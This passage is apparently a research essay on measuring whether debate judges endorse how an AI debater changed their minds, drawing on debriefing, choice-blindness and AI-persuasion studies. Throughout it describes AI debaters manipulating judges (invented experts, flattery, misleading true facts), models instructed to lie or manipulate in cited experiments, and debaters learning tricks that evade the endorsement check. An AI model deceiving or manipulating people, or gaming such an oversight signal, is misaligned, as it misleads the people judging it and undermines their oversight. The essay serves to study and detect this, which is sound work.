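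People may have been right to pay little attention to some of these labels. Knowing that an AI system wrote a message reveals almost nothing about whether its arguments are good, and a book can be worth reading even if somebody paid to promote it. The warning about political bias did give people a reason to think that the model was working against them, but it did not identify any bad argument either.

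A debate judge already knows that both speakers are AI systems trying to win. An account of influence that only repeated this would give the judge no reason to reconsider anything in particular. If b2 then equalled b1, researchers would learn nothing about whether the judge could still hold the belief after a real explanation.

### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Psychologists have long had a practical interest in undoing false beliefs, because they sometimes deceive participants in their experiments and have to correct those beliefs afterwards. In the classic study *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task. They told each participant that she had done well or badly, regardless of her answers, and later explained that they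 had decided the result at random in advance.

Participants understood the explanation, but those told they had done well still tended to rate their own ability more highly than did those told they had done badly. Observers who watched the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their mistaken impressions. This is probably because people had already explained the result to themselves. Someone told she is good at spotting real suicide notes may remember how well she understands her friends, and she still has that memory after learning that the score was fake.

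Ross and his co-authors also tried a fuller debriefing that discussed how such impressions persist. This generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves. An account of influence may therefore need to explain why a belief can feel well supported after its original source is gone.

Experiments on memory show a similar benefit from detail. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed people a short video of a theft and then asked leading questions containing false details, such as a red jacket when the real one was grey. About a week after an ordinary debriefing, some people still gave the false answers. In a second experiment with 439 people, an enhanced debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated the effect.

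Other memory experiments have also been fairly encouraging. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants came to believe that a made-up event had happened to them. That fell to 6.8% immediately after debriefing and was 8% among those who answered a follow-up three days later. In *Debriefing works*, people's belief in fake news stories had fallen a week after a detailed debriefing, and they found the debunked stories less believable than fake stories they hadn't seen.

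People can still remember something vividly after they stop believing it. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment that convinced some people they had taken a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon. After learning the truth, one of them said, "I really still have images of the balloon." *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports that after debriefing, doctored videos no longer affected what people believed they had done, but still had some effect on what they seemed to remember. A judge who learns why a debater told the story of the dying fish could lower their credence and still picture that fish the next time they shop for dinner.

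These experiments involved plain facts about jackets and balloon rides, and researchers could say exactly what was false. Opinions that people have themselves argued for may be harder to correct. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes research by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people wrote about social issues with help from a biased AI writing assistant. Their attitudes shifted, and most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. Warning some people about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did debriefing others right afterwards.

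These participants were writing, which probably matters. Once people have put an argument in their own words, they can regard it as theirs, and if they are told only that the assistant was biased, they don't learn which of their sentences to doubt. Debate judges write much less, but they ask questions and note reasons. An account that covers only the debater's speeches may miss the reasons a judge worked out in response.

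### Choices that people keep

The e-book experiments directly tested whether people stand by a choice after learning how they were influenced. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Depending on the group, 30% to 39% kept it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had actively promoted books, so most people who had kept a book still wanted it.

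The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the "Sponsored" labels from the start, which suggests that many of them had never connected the labels with their choice. The figures also include people who had picked books that nobody promoted, so they may understate the effect on people the chatbot had steered.

One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. This is a nudge, a change in how options appear that steers people without removing any of them. Disclosing the placement had no significant effect, but there was little effect to undo, since only 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book and 20% would have done so by chance. When a chatbot placed sponsored books first in its recommendations, 26.8% of people chose one, and the share of people keeping their book fell by 3.2 points after disclosure.

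Keeping a promoted book isn't necessarily a mistake, and neither is keeping a well-supported belief that began with a trick. It is worrying only when the account of how the judge was moved takes away their reasons for the belief and they still hold it just as strongly.

### When a correction goes too far

The strongest evidence that people can give up a belief produced by AI comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

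People who had heard the case for the theory then read that the model might have invented evidence. They also talked to a fresh copy of a model, which had the whole transcript, including the secret instructions, and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant rated a theory about chemtrails at 49 before the conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

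The correction lowered belief below its starting level, whereas only removing the effect of the false claims should have returned it roughly to that level. The further drop presumably occurred because the correcting model also supplied evidence against the theory, such as the ordinary explanation for the trails behind aircraft. Anger at the deception may have contributed too. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Costello and colleagues didn't give the same correction to people who had heard no argument.

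In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also went through a corrective conversation. The correction again reversed the effect of the false arguments but preserved the effect of the debunking. This is much better evidence than the DISARM result that a correction can discriminate between the two, because both groups received one and only one group abandoned its new belief.

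The correcting model could do this because it had facts to cite. A speech that misleads by selecting which facts to present is harder to correct. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by presenting true facts without their context. Checking such a speech claim by claim would turn up few errors, and in an ethical debate the most important disagreement may not be about facts. A model that "corrected" the view that a fish's suffering outweighs a meal would be arguing for the other side.

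### Timing, mechanism and replacement

Three features of a disclosure explain much of this pattern, though none explains all of it. One is timing. Greenspan and Loftus note that warnings generally work better before people encounter misinformation than afterwards. Someone who expects a trick can examine a claim when they first encounter it, whereas someone who learns of the trick later has to find everything they have since concluded from the claim. The labels in the DISARM experiment had the advantage of appearing while people were still talking to the model.

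An early warning isn't enough, since warnings failed with the writing assistant and did little in the e-book experiment. But an account given after a debate will probably undo less than the 78% that DISARM prevented. Researchers could instead show judges an account after each speech. That might protect the judges better, but b1 would no longer measure the debate's effect without any explanation, so there would be nothing to compare b2 with.

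A b2 close to b1 is therefore weaker evidence of good reasons than it looks, because a late account is less likely to change a belief that has already settled. Researchers should ask for b2 as soon as the judge has read the account, before the judge has time to find more reasons for the belief. They should also avoid asking judges to defend their verdict between b1 and b2, since writing a defence could make the belief harder to change.

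The content of the disclosure matters at least as much. People gave up false beliefs most readily when they learned exactly what was false, or how their impression had formed and why it might last. Hearing only that a source was artificial, sponsored or biased helped them much less. If an account says only that "the debater used emotional language", an unchanged b2 shows that this description didn't impress the judge. If the account identifies the story the debater told and the judge's question that prompted it, an unchanged b2 is much stronger evidence of endorsement.

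Following Ross and his co-authors' fuller debriefing, researchers could add a general explanation, such as that people often keep a belief after its source turns out to be false. This could help judges notice reasons they had invented to support their new view, but it would also hint that they should change their minds. Researchers can measure the hint's effect by giving the same explanation to judges who heard a fair speech, whose credences shouldn't fall much.

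People also give up a false explanation more easily if they have another to replace it. Greenspan and Loftus list an alternative narrative among the things that make a retraction more effective. Without one, people may go on using the discredited information, just as jurors' verdicts reflect evidence that a judge has told them to ignore. The chemtrail correction worked well partly because it told people what the trails were.

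In the fish debate, a judge who learns that a debater invented a biologist still wants to know whether fish feel pain. Telling them what real biologists have found would help answer that, but b2 would then combine their reactions to the deception and to the new evidence. It is better to ask for b2 after describing only the deception, then provide the missing evidence and ask for one more credence. The retained change should be calculated from b2, while the later credence better reflects what the judge now thinks about fish pain.

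### What b2 measures

Ideally, b2 is the credence the judge would have if they gave no weight to whatever the account discredited and left the weight of everything else unchanged. Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.40 that eating farmed fish is wrong, or odds of 2 to 3. Sound experiments on pain multiply those odds by 2.25, and the invented biologist then doubles them. This brings the odds to 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. Without the biologist, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, so b2 should be 0.60.

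No judge can do this calculation precisely, and a story that changes what a judge cares about may not work like a multiplier. But the example shows that neither staying at 0.75 nor returning to 0.40 is automatically reasonable. A judge could arrive at each possible answer for good or bad reasons.

| b2 | If the judge has reasoned well | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | They never relied on the biologist | Habit, a wish to seem consistent, or an account too vague to act on |
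| 0.60 | They dropped the biologist and kept the experiments | They split the difference between their earlier answers |
| 0.40 | The experiments had not moved them | They now distrust the whole speech, or think researchers want them to go back |
| 0.30 | They take the deception as evidence that the case is weak | Anger at the debater, or arguments against the claim in the account itself |

The inference in the last row is sometimes sound. A human expert who invents a source may do so because no real one exists. But a debater trained to win might invent a biologist just because judges respond to biologists, so judges can infer much less from its deception about the strength of its case.

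Researchers can't tell from one judge's b2 which explanation is right, but they can check whether an account works as intended on average. They show some judges the full debate followed by the account, and others the same debate without the biologist or the account. Suppose the second group ends at an average of 0.60. If the readers of the account have an average b2 of 0.70, the account has undone only a third of the biologist's 0.15 effect. If their average is 0.45, it has also led them to discount good reasons. As with b0 and b1, researchers can measure how much credences drift anyway by having a comparison group read something unrelated.

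This comparison gives researchers a standard for b2 that doesn't require them to know whether eating fish is wrong. Like other removal tests, it works only for averages. For a single judge, asking which reasons remain is useful but fallible, partly because people sometimes defend answers they never gave, an effect called choice blindness.

Judges may also respond to the researchers more than to the account. Greenspan and Loftus describe a model in which people who learn that a memory is false weigh the quality of that information against the strength of the memory, but also consider the consequences of disagreeing with the person who provided it. A judge given an authoritative account might lower their credence out of politeness. Others, who have just learned that one speaker deceived them, may suspect that the account is deceptive too and refuse to change their credence. Researchers can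 reduce both problems by telling judges in advance that some accounts describe fair speeches.

They should also ask a sample of judges for their credence again a week later, when a judge may have forgotten the account but still remember the fish. If a credence that fell from 0.75 to 0.60 has returned to 0.75, and the judge has learned nothing new since, then the first b2 made the account look more effective than it was.

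## Asking for endorsement and checking the answer

After stating b2, the judge gives the endorsement score, e, which rates how much they approve of the way the debate changed their mind. Almost any judge will give a number when asked, but it is harder to make sure that all judges are answering the same question and know enough about themselves to answer it.

### A specimen questionnaire

In the fish debate, a judge could answer question 1 before hearing any arguments, and the rest after reading the account of influence.

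1. Would it be fair for a debater to choose an example because of something it had guessed about your own life? (0, clearly unfair, to 10, clearly fair. Similar questions cover flattery, omitted evidence and other moves.)
2. According to the account, which passage made the bigger difference to judges on average?
3. How likely do you now think it is that eating farmed fish is wrong? (0 to 100)
4. Think only about how the speech influenced you, as the account describes it. Leave aside whether you agree with its conclusion. How do you feel about this as a way of changing what you believe? (0, I strongly object; 4, I have some objection; 8, I have no objection; 10, I am glad of it)
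5. Suppose you had known beforehand what the debater was going to do. Would you have let it go ahead? (Yes, no, not sure)
6. Suppose the other debater had done the same thing to argue for the opposite view. Would your answer to question 4 be higher, lower or the same?
7. If you object to anything, which sentence of the account describes it?
8. What are your reasons for your present view?

Question 3 gives b2, and e is the answer to question 4 divided by 10. The labels on question 4 follow Quante's presumption of autonomy, so e is 0.8 for a judge with no objection. Question 4 is about a way of changing beliefs, not merely about how the judge was treated.

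Question 2 checks that the judge has understood the account, which researchers can't take for granted. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), 1,851 people read a short piece of moral advice, but only 767 could later identify both who had given the advice and what it recommended.

Questions 1 and 5 are about advance consent, which can differ from approval in hindsight, so their answers should not count toward e. They still help researchers interpret the score. For example, a conflict between the answers to questions 1 and 4 may mean that the debate changed the judge's standard. Question 6 identifies judges who object to a method only when they dislike the outcome.

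### Wording, order and timing

Like the account of influence, question 4 should avoid the word "manipulated". It should also ask about only one thing. After revealing their chatbot's hidden aim, Smith and colleagues used a single scale to ask whether learning of it had changed people's opinion of the chatbot, its information or both. Someone who distrusted the chatbot but still believed its information could give the same answer as someone who rejected everything. The same questionnaire's separate ratings of the advice for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness are a better model.

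Asking judges what they think of a debater is a poor substitute for asking how it influenced them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was. It didn't reliably change how right they thought they were, or how willing they were to make amends.

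Overall approval can also hide a trade-off. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers could edit a paragraph that an AI system had written to express their political views. Some first had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the paragraph or preferred it to their own. Without a warning, 57.8% preferred the AI's version. They may have decided that clearer prose was worth some distortion. A judge who enjoyed a gripping speech could make a similar trade-off, so question 4 covers only the influence.

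Researchers can measure how much the wording matters by asking half the judges how objectionable the influence was and reverse-scoring their answers. If the average e is 0.70 with one wording and 0.55 with the other, small differences between debaters mean little unless every judge answered the same wording.

The order of the questions could also affect the answers. A judge who has just repeated a credence of 0.75 may approve of the process to avoid looking foolish. If question 4 came first, a judge who had just condemned the process might feel obliged to lower their credence. The belief question should normally come first, because b2 is meant to measure the judge's credence after the account, unaffected by their own verdict on it. Reversing the order for a random sample of judges would show how large the effect is.

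Judges who answer immediately still remember the speech, but they may be angry or embarrassed. A week later they may be calmer but have forgotten what the debater did. Researchers can ask at both times, provided they show judges the account again the second time.

### Defending an opinion one never gave

Even if the questionnaire is as clear as possible, judges might be unable to report their own attitudes reliably. The most striking evidence for this comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that an answer or choice presented as theirs is not the one they made.

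Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people in a park to complete a survey about morality, using a scale from 1 to 9. Of these, 81 rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism.

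The survey used a conjuring trick. Some statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a new set of statements, some with the opposite meaning. Their marks stayed in place, so someone who had strongly favoured banning surveillance now appeared to favour allowing it. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

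Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues. These figures include people who said something had felt wrong only after the researchers explained the trick. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. The unnoticed reversals moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. Even when people had originally chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31.4% of reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

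Many participants then argued for the reversed opinion. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each one supported. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

This doesn't show that these people had no moral views. They were shown what looked like their own answers, and most of us would doubt our memory before we doubted a sheet of paper we had just filled in. But an account of what influenced a judge has a similar authority, and the judge is even less likely to catch a mistake in it. The people who filled in the sheet once knew which box they had ticked, while the judge may never have known which passage changed their mind.

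### When explaining an opinion strengthens it

Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end of the session, so they couldn't tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, with 140 people in one experiment and 232 in another. Participants rated political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read the displayed answers aloud and confirmed them, while the others also explained their reasons. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

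Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50.4% in the second. The table shows how often their later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones.

| When they rated the proposal again | Altered answer, accepted | Altered answer, corrected | Unaltered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| Experiment 1, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
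| Experiment 2, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 2, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

Participants who explained an altered answer they had accepted changed their views more than those who only confirmed it. In the two experiments combined, those who only confirmed the answer moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale, and about 10 points of that change remained a week later. Those who also explained it moved about 30 points, and about 20 remained. The experimenters had offered no arguments, so the participants had persuaded themselves.

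A weakness of this comparison is that it includes only people who accepted the alteration. People who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the altered ones (53.3% against 43.6% in the first experiment, and 55.6% against 45.7% in the second), although these differences could be due to chance. If explaining helps people with firmer views notice the error, those who still accept it may be the people whose views are easiest to change. Across all altered answers, whether accepted or corrected, explaining added only about 3 points to the initial change, which could also be due to chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not change more.

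Asking for reasons may therefore help some people discover that an opinion isn't theirs while making others more attached to it. Researchers still have good reason to put question 8 last, because a judge who has just written a paragraph defending a credence of 0.75 will find it harder to say that a trick produced it. Researchers could also ask a randomly chosen half of the judges for reasons. If that half still has a higher credence than the other half a week later, writing the reasons probably entrenched the belief.

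It would be useful to know in advance which judges are likely to notice a mistake. In a study from Strandberg's (2020) doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, 118 people explained six of their answers to political questions, three of which had been altered. They corrected 58.4% of the alterations, and were more likely to correct an alteration when their original answer was more extreme. No other measure reliably predicted correction, including the issue's importance to them, how committed they felt to their view, their enjoyment of demanding thought and their interest in politics. However, the sample was small, and the earlier experiments had found that confidence and scores on a short test of reflective reasoning did predict correction.

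The finding about extreme answers suggests that the endorsement test is less reliable for undecided judges, the ones debate helps most. A judge who starts at 0.40 is probably less likely to notice a false account of their opinions than one who starts at 0.05.

When people corrected an answer, they rarely suspected a trick. In 36.8% of cases they said they had made a mistake, such as misreading the question, and in 33.9% they blamed the equipment. In the other 29.2% they said they had changed their mind, but their corrected answers were generally close to the original ones, so people can also report a change of mind that never happened.

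### Knowing what moved you

Judges also need some idea of what caused their opinions. Strandberg's thesis describes two experiments, published by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, that suggest people often don't have this knowledge. In one, people watched a film while loud construction work went on outside. They said the noise had spoiled their enjoyment, yet they rated the film as highly as people who had watched it without the noise. In the other, shoppers chose from a row of identical nightgowns or stockings and tended to prefer those on the right. They said they had chosen for the quality or the knit, and nobody mentioned the position.

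Critics have objected that comparing groups doesn't show that any particular viewer was wrong about the noise, which may have bothered some people. And a shopper who said that one pair of stockings seemed better made could have been describing a real impression, even if the pair's position had created it. But the studies do show that people can blame something that made no overall difference and overlook something that did. A judge might likewise attribute a change of mind to the sad story when it mostly came from the pain experiments, or the reverse.

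Krügel and colleagues found a similar problem with moral advice from ChatGPT. They asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, and got answers on both sides. Participants read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a stranger into its path. The advice changed their judgments in both versions, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human adviser. In the version with the stranger, it reversed the majority view.

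When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. Most of them may have been right. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the judgments participants thought they would have made without it should have been about the same in both groups. These judgments still differed according to which advice people had read.

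People more readily saw the advice's influence on others than on themselves. Only 67% thought other participants would have judged the same way without the advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this tendency, known as the third-person effect, as one reason their warnings may have failed, since people can agree that flattery distorts judgment but assume it distorts somebody else's.

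Advice doesn't always have this effect. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), two studies with 1,925 people found that ChatGPT's advice influenced some decisions about as much as an expert's but did not affect others, particularly those based on negative emotions. People can also feel more persuaded than they are. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants found the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but it made no difference to their donations.

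In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when a chatbot promoted sponsored books without labels, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. These people may have been unusually observant, but the result suggests that people sometimes have the information they need and don't think to use it. An account of influence could prompt them to do so.

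Judges can also answer question 4 without knowing what changed their minds, because the researchers supply the causes and ask only whether the judge approves of being influenced in that way. For example, a judge can object to flattery without being able to tell whether it worked on them. So e is more reliable evidence of the judge's standards than of what happened, and any error in the researchers' account will carry over into the score. Even the standards may be unstable, since the participants in the park misremembered their moral principles as often as their views on current issues.

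### Approval now and regret later

A judge who approves today may feel differently after seeing where the belief has led. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using automated tools to find ones that might distort users' picture of reality, replace their moral judgments or take over decisions that should express their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

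In one group of about 50, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted stories. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most of the users in this group kept believing the stories.

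The contrast matters for debate because debate changes beliefs. Someone who sends a badly judged message finds out from the angry reply, but a false belief can feel like an insight for as long as the person holds it. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who realised the mistake later. They also didn't track whether individual users who gave a good rating went on to regret the conversation, and those users had never read an account of how it had influenced them. The thumbs-up ratings are therefore a reason to be wary of asking for approval without such an account, but they are weaker evidence about endorsement given after reading one.

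Studies that questioned the same people again later have found mixed results. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated AI answers soon after getting them and again about 44 hours later. They revised their trust in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. This is weak evidence, since there were only eight participants and they mostly wanted help with homework. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalised chatbots over several sessions and found no significant increase in regret about decisions or about sharing information, compared with non-personalised ones.

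Later regret is useful when events provide new evidence, as they did for the person with the outdated policy. But someone who has changed their mind about fish may eat lentils for a year without learning whether the debater misled them. A judge's lack of regret after a month is therefore weak evidence that they were right to approve.

### Rejecting a fair argument

A judge can also score a good argument too low. According to persuasion knowledge theory, people tend to resist when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) bases a general warning about chatbots on this theory. Such resistance is a sensible defence against tricks, but people can resist an argument without finding a fault in it.

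People who saw the strongest version of DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias changed their minds less, rated the truthful model as less persuasive, and were less willing to let an AI system challenge their opinions again. A judge who reads a hostile account of one debate might similarly judge the next debater less favorably before it has said anything.

When people reverse a choice after learning how they were influenced, it can be hard to tell resentment from good sense. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, some people in the e-book experiments gave up the book they had earlier kept. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as reactance, an urge to reassert one's freedom after feeling pushed. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship was no sign that a book was bad. But people who had relied on the chatbot's praise had a reason to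 reconsider, and nobody can say which of them would have enjoyed the book.

Embarrassment could push scores in either direction. A judge who learns that a story about a fish affected them because they were grieving for a pet may feel foolish and give a low score to distance themselves from their reaction. Another judge, equally embarrassed, may insist that the story had no effect and give a high score. Researchers should keep judges' answers private and tell them that most people respond to such stories.

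Question 7 helps to separate these reactions from a specific complaint. A judge who marks the sentence about the debater guessing at their grief has identified something the debater could have done differently, whereas a judge who marks only the statement that the debater was trying to win has objected to something true of every speech in every debate. The judge's scores for accounts of plain, well-supported arguments are also useful. A judge who gives those 0.3 as well probably dislikes being influenced at all, so their 0.3 for the story is weak evidence of a problem with the story itself.

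### Checking the score

Researchers can test whether judges are responding to what happened to them by giving some judges a wrong account of how their minds were changed. In the simplest version, the account comes from a different debate, such as one about fish. A judge who rates passages they never heard without objecting hasn't been reading carefully, and their other scores deserve little weight.

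A subtler false account describes the right debate but swaps the two effects, so that the story seems to have raised the average credence by 0.17 and the pain experiments by 0.06. Researchers would also ask judges how well the account matches their own sense of what changed their minds. If the true account averages 6.8 out of 10 and the false one 6.5, judges can barely tell them apart. Their endorsement might still fall when the story seems more important, which would show that they are applying a standard to what they read, but also confirm that they can't catch the researchers' mistakes. These scores should never count towards a reward, and the judges need a full correction afterwards, since false beliefs can persist after a brief correction.

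Repeating the questionnaire a week later shows how much of e is passing mood. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, a single score is noisy. Averaging both should raise the reliability to about 0.67, by the standard formula kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation and k is the number of scores. Averaging four would raise it to 0.8. A general rise in scores over the week suggests that anger has faded, while a general fall suggests that judges were being polite at first.

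However, a stable score isn't necessarily correct. When people in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments had accepted an altered answer, they were still on the wrong side of the scale a week later in more than 40% of cases. A judge may repeat an endorsement because they remember giving it or have since found reasons for it. Averaging reduces random error, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

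Outsiders can help with that kind of mistake. They would read the debate and the account, without seeing the judge's answers, and rate the same process on the same scale. They should include people on both sides of the question, because those who already think fish farming is wrong may forgive a trick that supports their view. Suppose judges give flattery an average of 0.75 and outsiders give it 0.45, while both groups give the pain experiments about 0.85. Then the judges may be reluctant to admit that flattery worked on them. If outsiders give lower ratings to everything, including the experiments, they may just think other people are easily led.

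Outsiders can't overrule the judge, because the endorsement test relies on the judge's own standards. They also don't know what it was like to hear that story while grieving. Researchers can avoid both problems by having each judge review someone else's debate as an outsider. If a judge objects to flattery that swayed a stranger, but a week later excuses the same flattery in a debate where it swayed them, the first answer is probably the better guide to their standards.

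## Trying the test on planted manipulation

Repeated questions and outside ratings can show that a judge's endorsement is unstable or self-serving, but not how often judges endorse a change of mind that manipulation caused. To measure that, researchers need debates in which they planted the manipulation themselves and so know where it is. They should test endorsement on such debates before using it to train any debater.

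### Two kinds of debate, two kinds of error

Researchers would prepare two versions of each debate. In both, one debater argues that eating farmed fish is wrong. The honest version uses only true, relevant evidence and fair arguments. In the other, researchers replace one passage with a manipulative one, such as testimony from an invented biologist. Each judge sees one version, chosen at random, and doesn't know which it is.

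Both versions have to argue for the same conclusion, because judges may forgive a trick that supports what they already believe. Other pairs should defend eating fish, in case judges are more suspicious of one side.

The judges then read an account of influence, state b2 and give an endorsement score. Suppose researchers count a change of belief as endorsed if e is at least 0.8, the score for a judge with no objection. Two errors are possible:

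- Judges can endorse manipulation. The rate of this error, f, is the share of manipulative changes that they endorse.
- Judges can reject honest persuasion. If they endorse a share h of honest changes, the rate of this error is 1 − h.

The test should count only judges who changed their minds, since a judge who ignored the biologist and kept their old opinion has not endorsed any manipulation. Even a judge who did change their mind may have been responding to the rest of the speech, so a third group should see the debate with the planted passage cut. If that group ends at the same average credence as the judges who saw the passage, the passage had no effect, and endorsing the change was not a mistake. Researchers can also ask judges to rate their endorsement of the planted passage separately, since a judge may reasonably approve of the speech as a whole.

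A high f could come from the judges' standards or from the account they read. To find out which, researchers can give some judges an account written by someone who knows about the planted manipulation, and others an account from the usual process, whose author doesn't know. If f is 0.1 with the informed account and 0.5 with the usual one, the judges' standards are fine but the usual account leaves out the manipulation. The second figure is the relevant one for training, where nobody will know what to look for.

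The trial has to be fairly large. With 100 manipulative changes and a true f of 0.3, the estimate would typically fall between 0.21 and 0.39. With 400 changes, the range narrows to about 0.26 to 0.34. If only half the judges change their minds, getting 400 changes takes 800 judges for the manipulative debates alone.

### What the error rates imply

Suppose a share m of all the changes of belief in training is manipulative. Among the changes that judges endorse, and that researchers therefore reward, the manipulative share is

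mf / (mf + (1 − m)h).

For example, if 300 of 1,000 changes are manipulative and h is 0.8, judges endorse 560 of the 700 honest changes. If f is 0.5, they also endorse 150 manipulative ones, which make up 21% of the 710 rewarded changes. The table shows how this share varies when h stays at 0.8.

| Manipulative share of all changes (m) | Share of manipulative changes endorsed (f) | Manipulative share of rewarded changes |
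|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 33% |

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a change is manipulative by f/h, so a stricter threshold for endorsement helps only if it lowers this ratio. If raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut f from 0.3 to 0.15 and h from 0.8 to 0.4, the same share of rewarded changes would be manipulative, and honest persuasion would be rewarded half as often.

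The share m could easily rise during training, because tricks can change more minds than honest arguments do. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it was free to lie and by 4.55 points when it had to be accurate. Suppose debaters had the same effects on judges, and judges' endorsement didn't depend on how far their beliefs had moved. With f at 0.5 and h at 0.8, lying would produce about 6 points of endorsed change per judge and honesty only 3.6, so manipulation would still be the better strategy even though the test caught half of it. Lying would lose this advantage once f fell below about 0.31. These estimates are rough, because the two belief figures come from separately recruited groups.

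Researchers can't observe m directly in real debates, but they can estimate it from r, the share of all changes that judges endorse. Since r = mf + (1 − m)h, m = (h − r)/(h − f). If f is 0.5 and h is 0.8, an r of 0.71 gives an m of 0.3, and an r of 0.56 gives an m of 0.8. A falling endorsement rate would therefore be a warning of more manipulation. But the calculation assumes that f and h are the same as in the trial. If debaters discover a trick that judges like, r will rise and the estimate of m will fall even though manipulation is becoming more common.

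An average f can hide such a trick. Suppose judges endorse 10% of the changes produced by each of four tactics and 90% of those produced by flattery. The average is only 26%, but a debater in training would soon learn to flatter. Researchers should report f separately for each tactic, and repeat the trial during training with tactics taken from the debaters' latest speeches.

### Material from existing experiments

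Several experiments have produced manipulative conversations and measured their effects. None measured anything quite like endorsement, and most, like the DISARM experiment, had no honest speaker arguing for the same conclusion.

The most useful comparison comes from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They compared a version of Gemini 3 Pro told to use manipulative tactics with one given only a secret goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent information. The two versions differed in persuasiveness on health supplements, but not on public policy. Among people who first preferred the supplement not being promoted, 55% switched after talking to the version with manipulative instructions, 41% after talking to the other version and 46% after reading the one-sided cards. When people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, the corresponding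 figures were 65%, 62% and 35%.

The supplement conversations are therefore the best place to start, since the instruction to manipulate seems to have changed minds there. But the researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, and the version without manipulative instructions wasn't an honest advocate, because it still hid its aim. To test endorsement, researchers would need to label manipulative tactics in the supplement conversations and add a version that argues openly and fairly for the same supplement. They would then give everyone an account of how they were influenced and ask for b2 and e.

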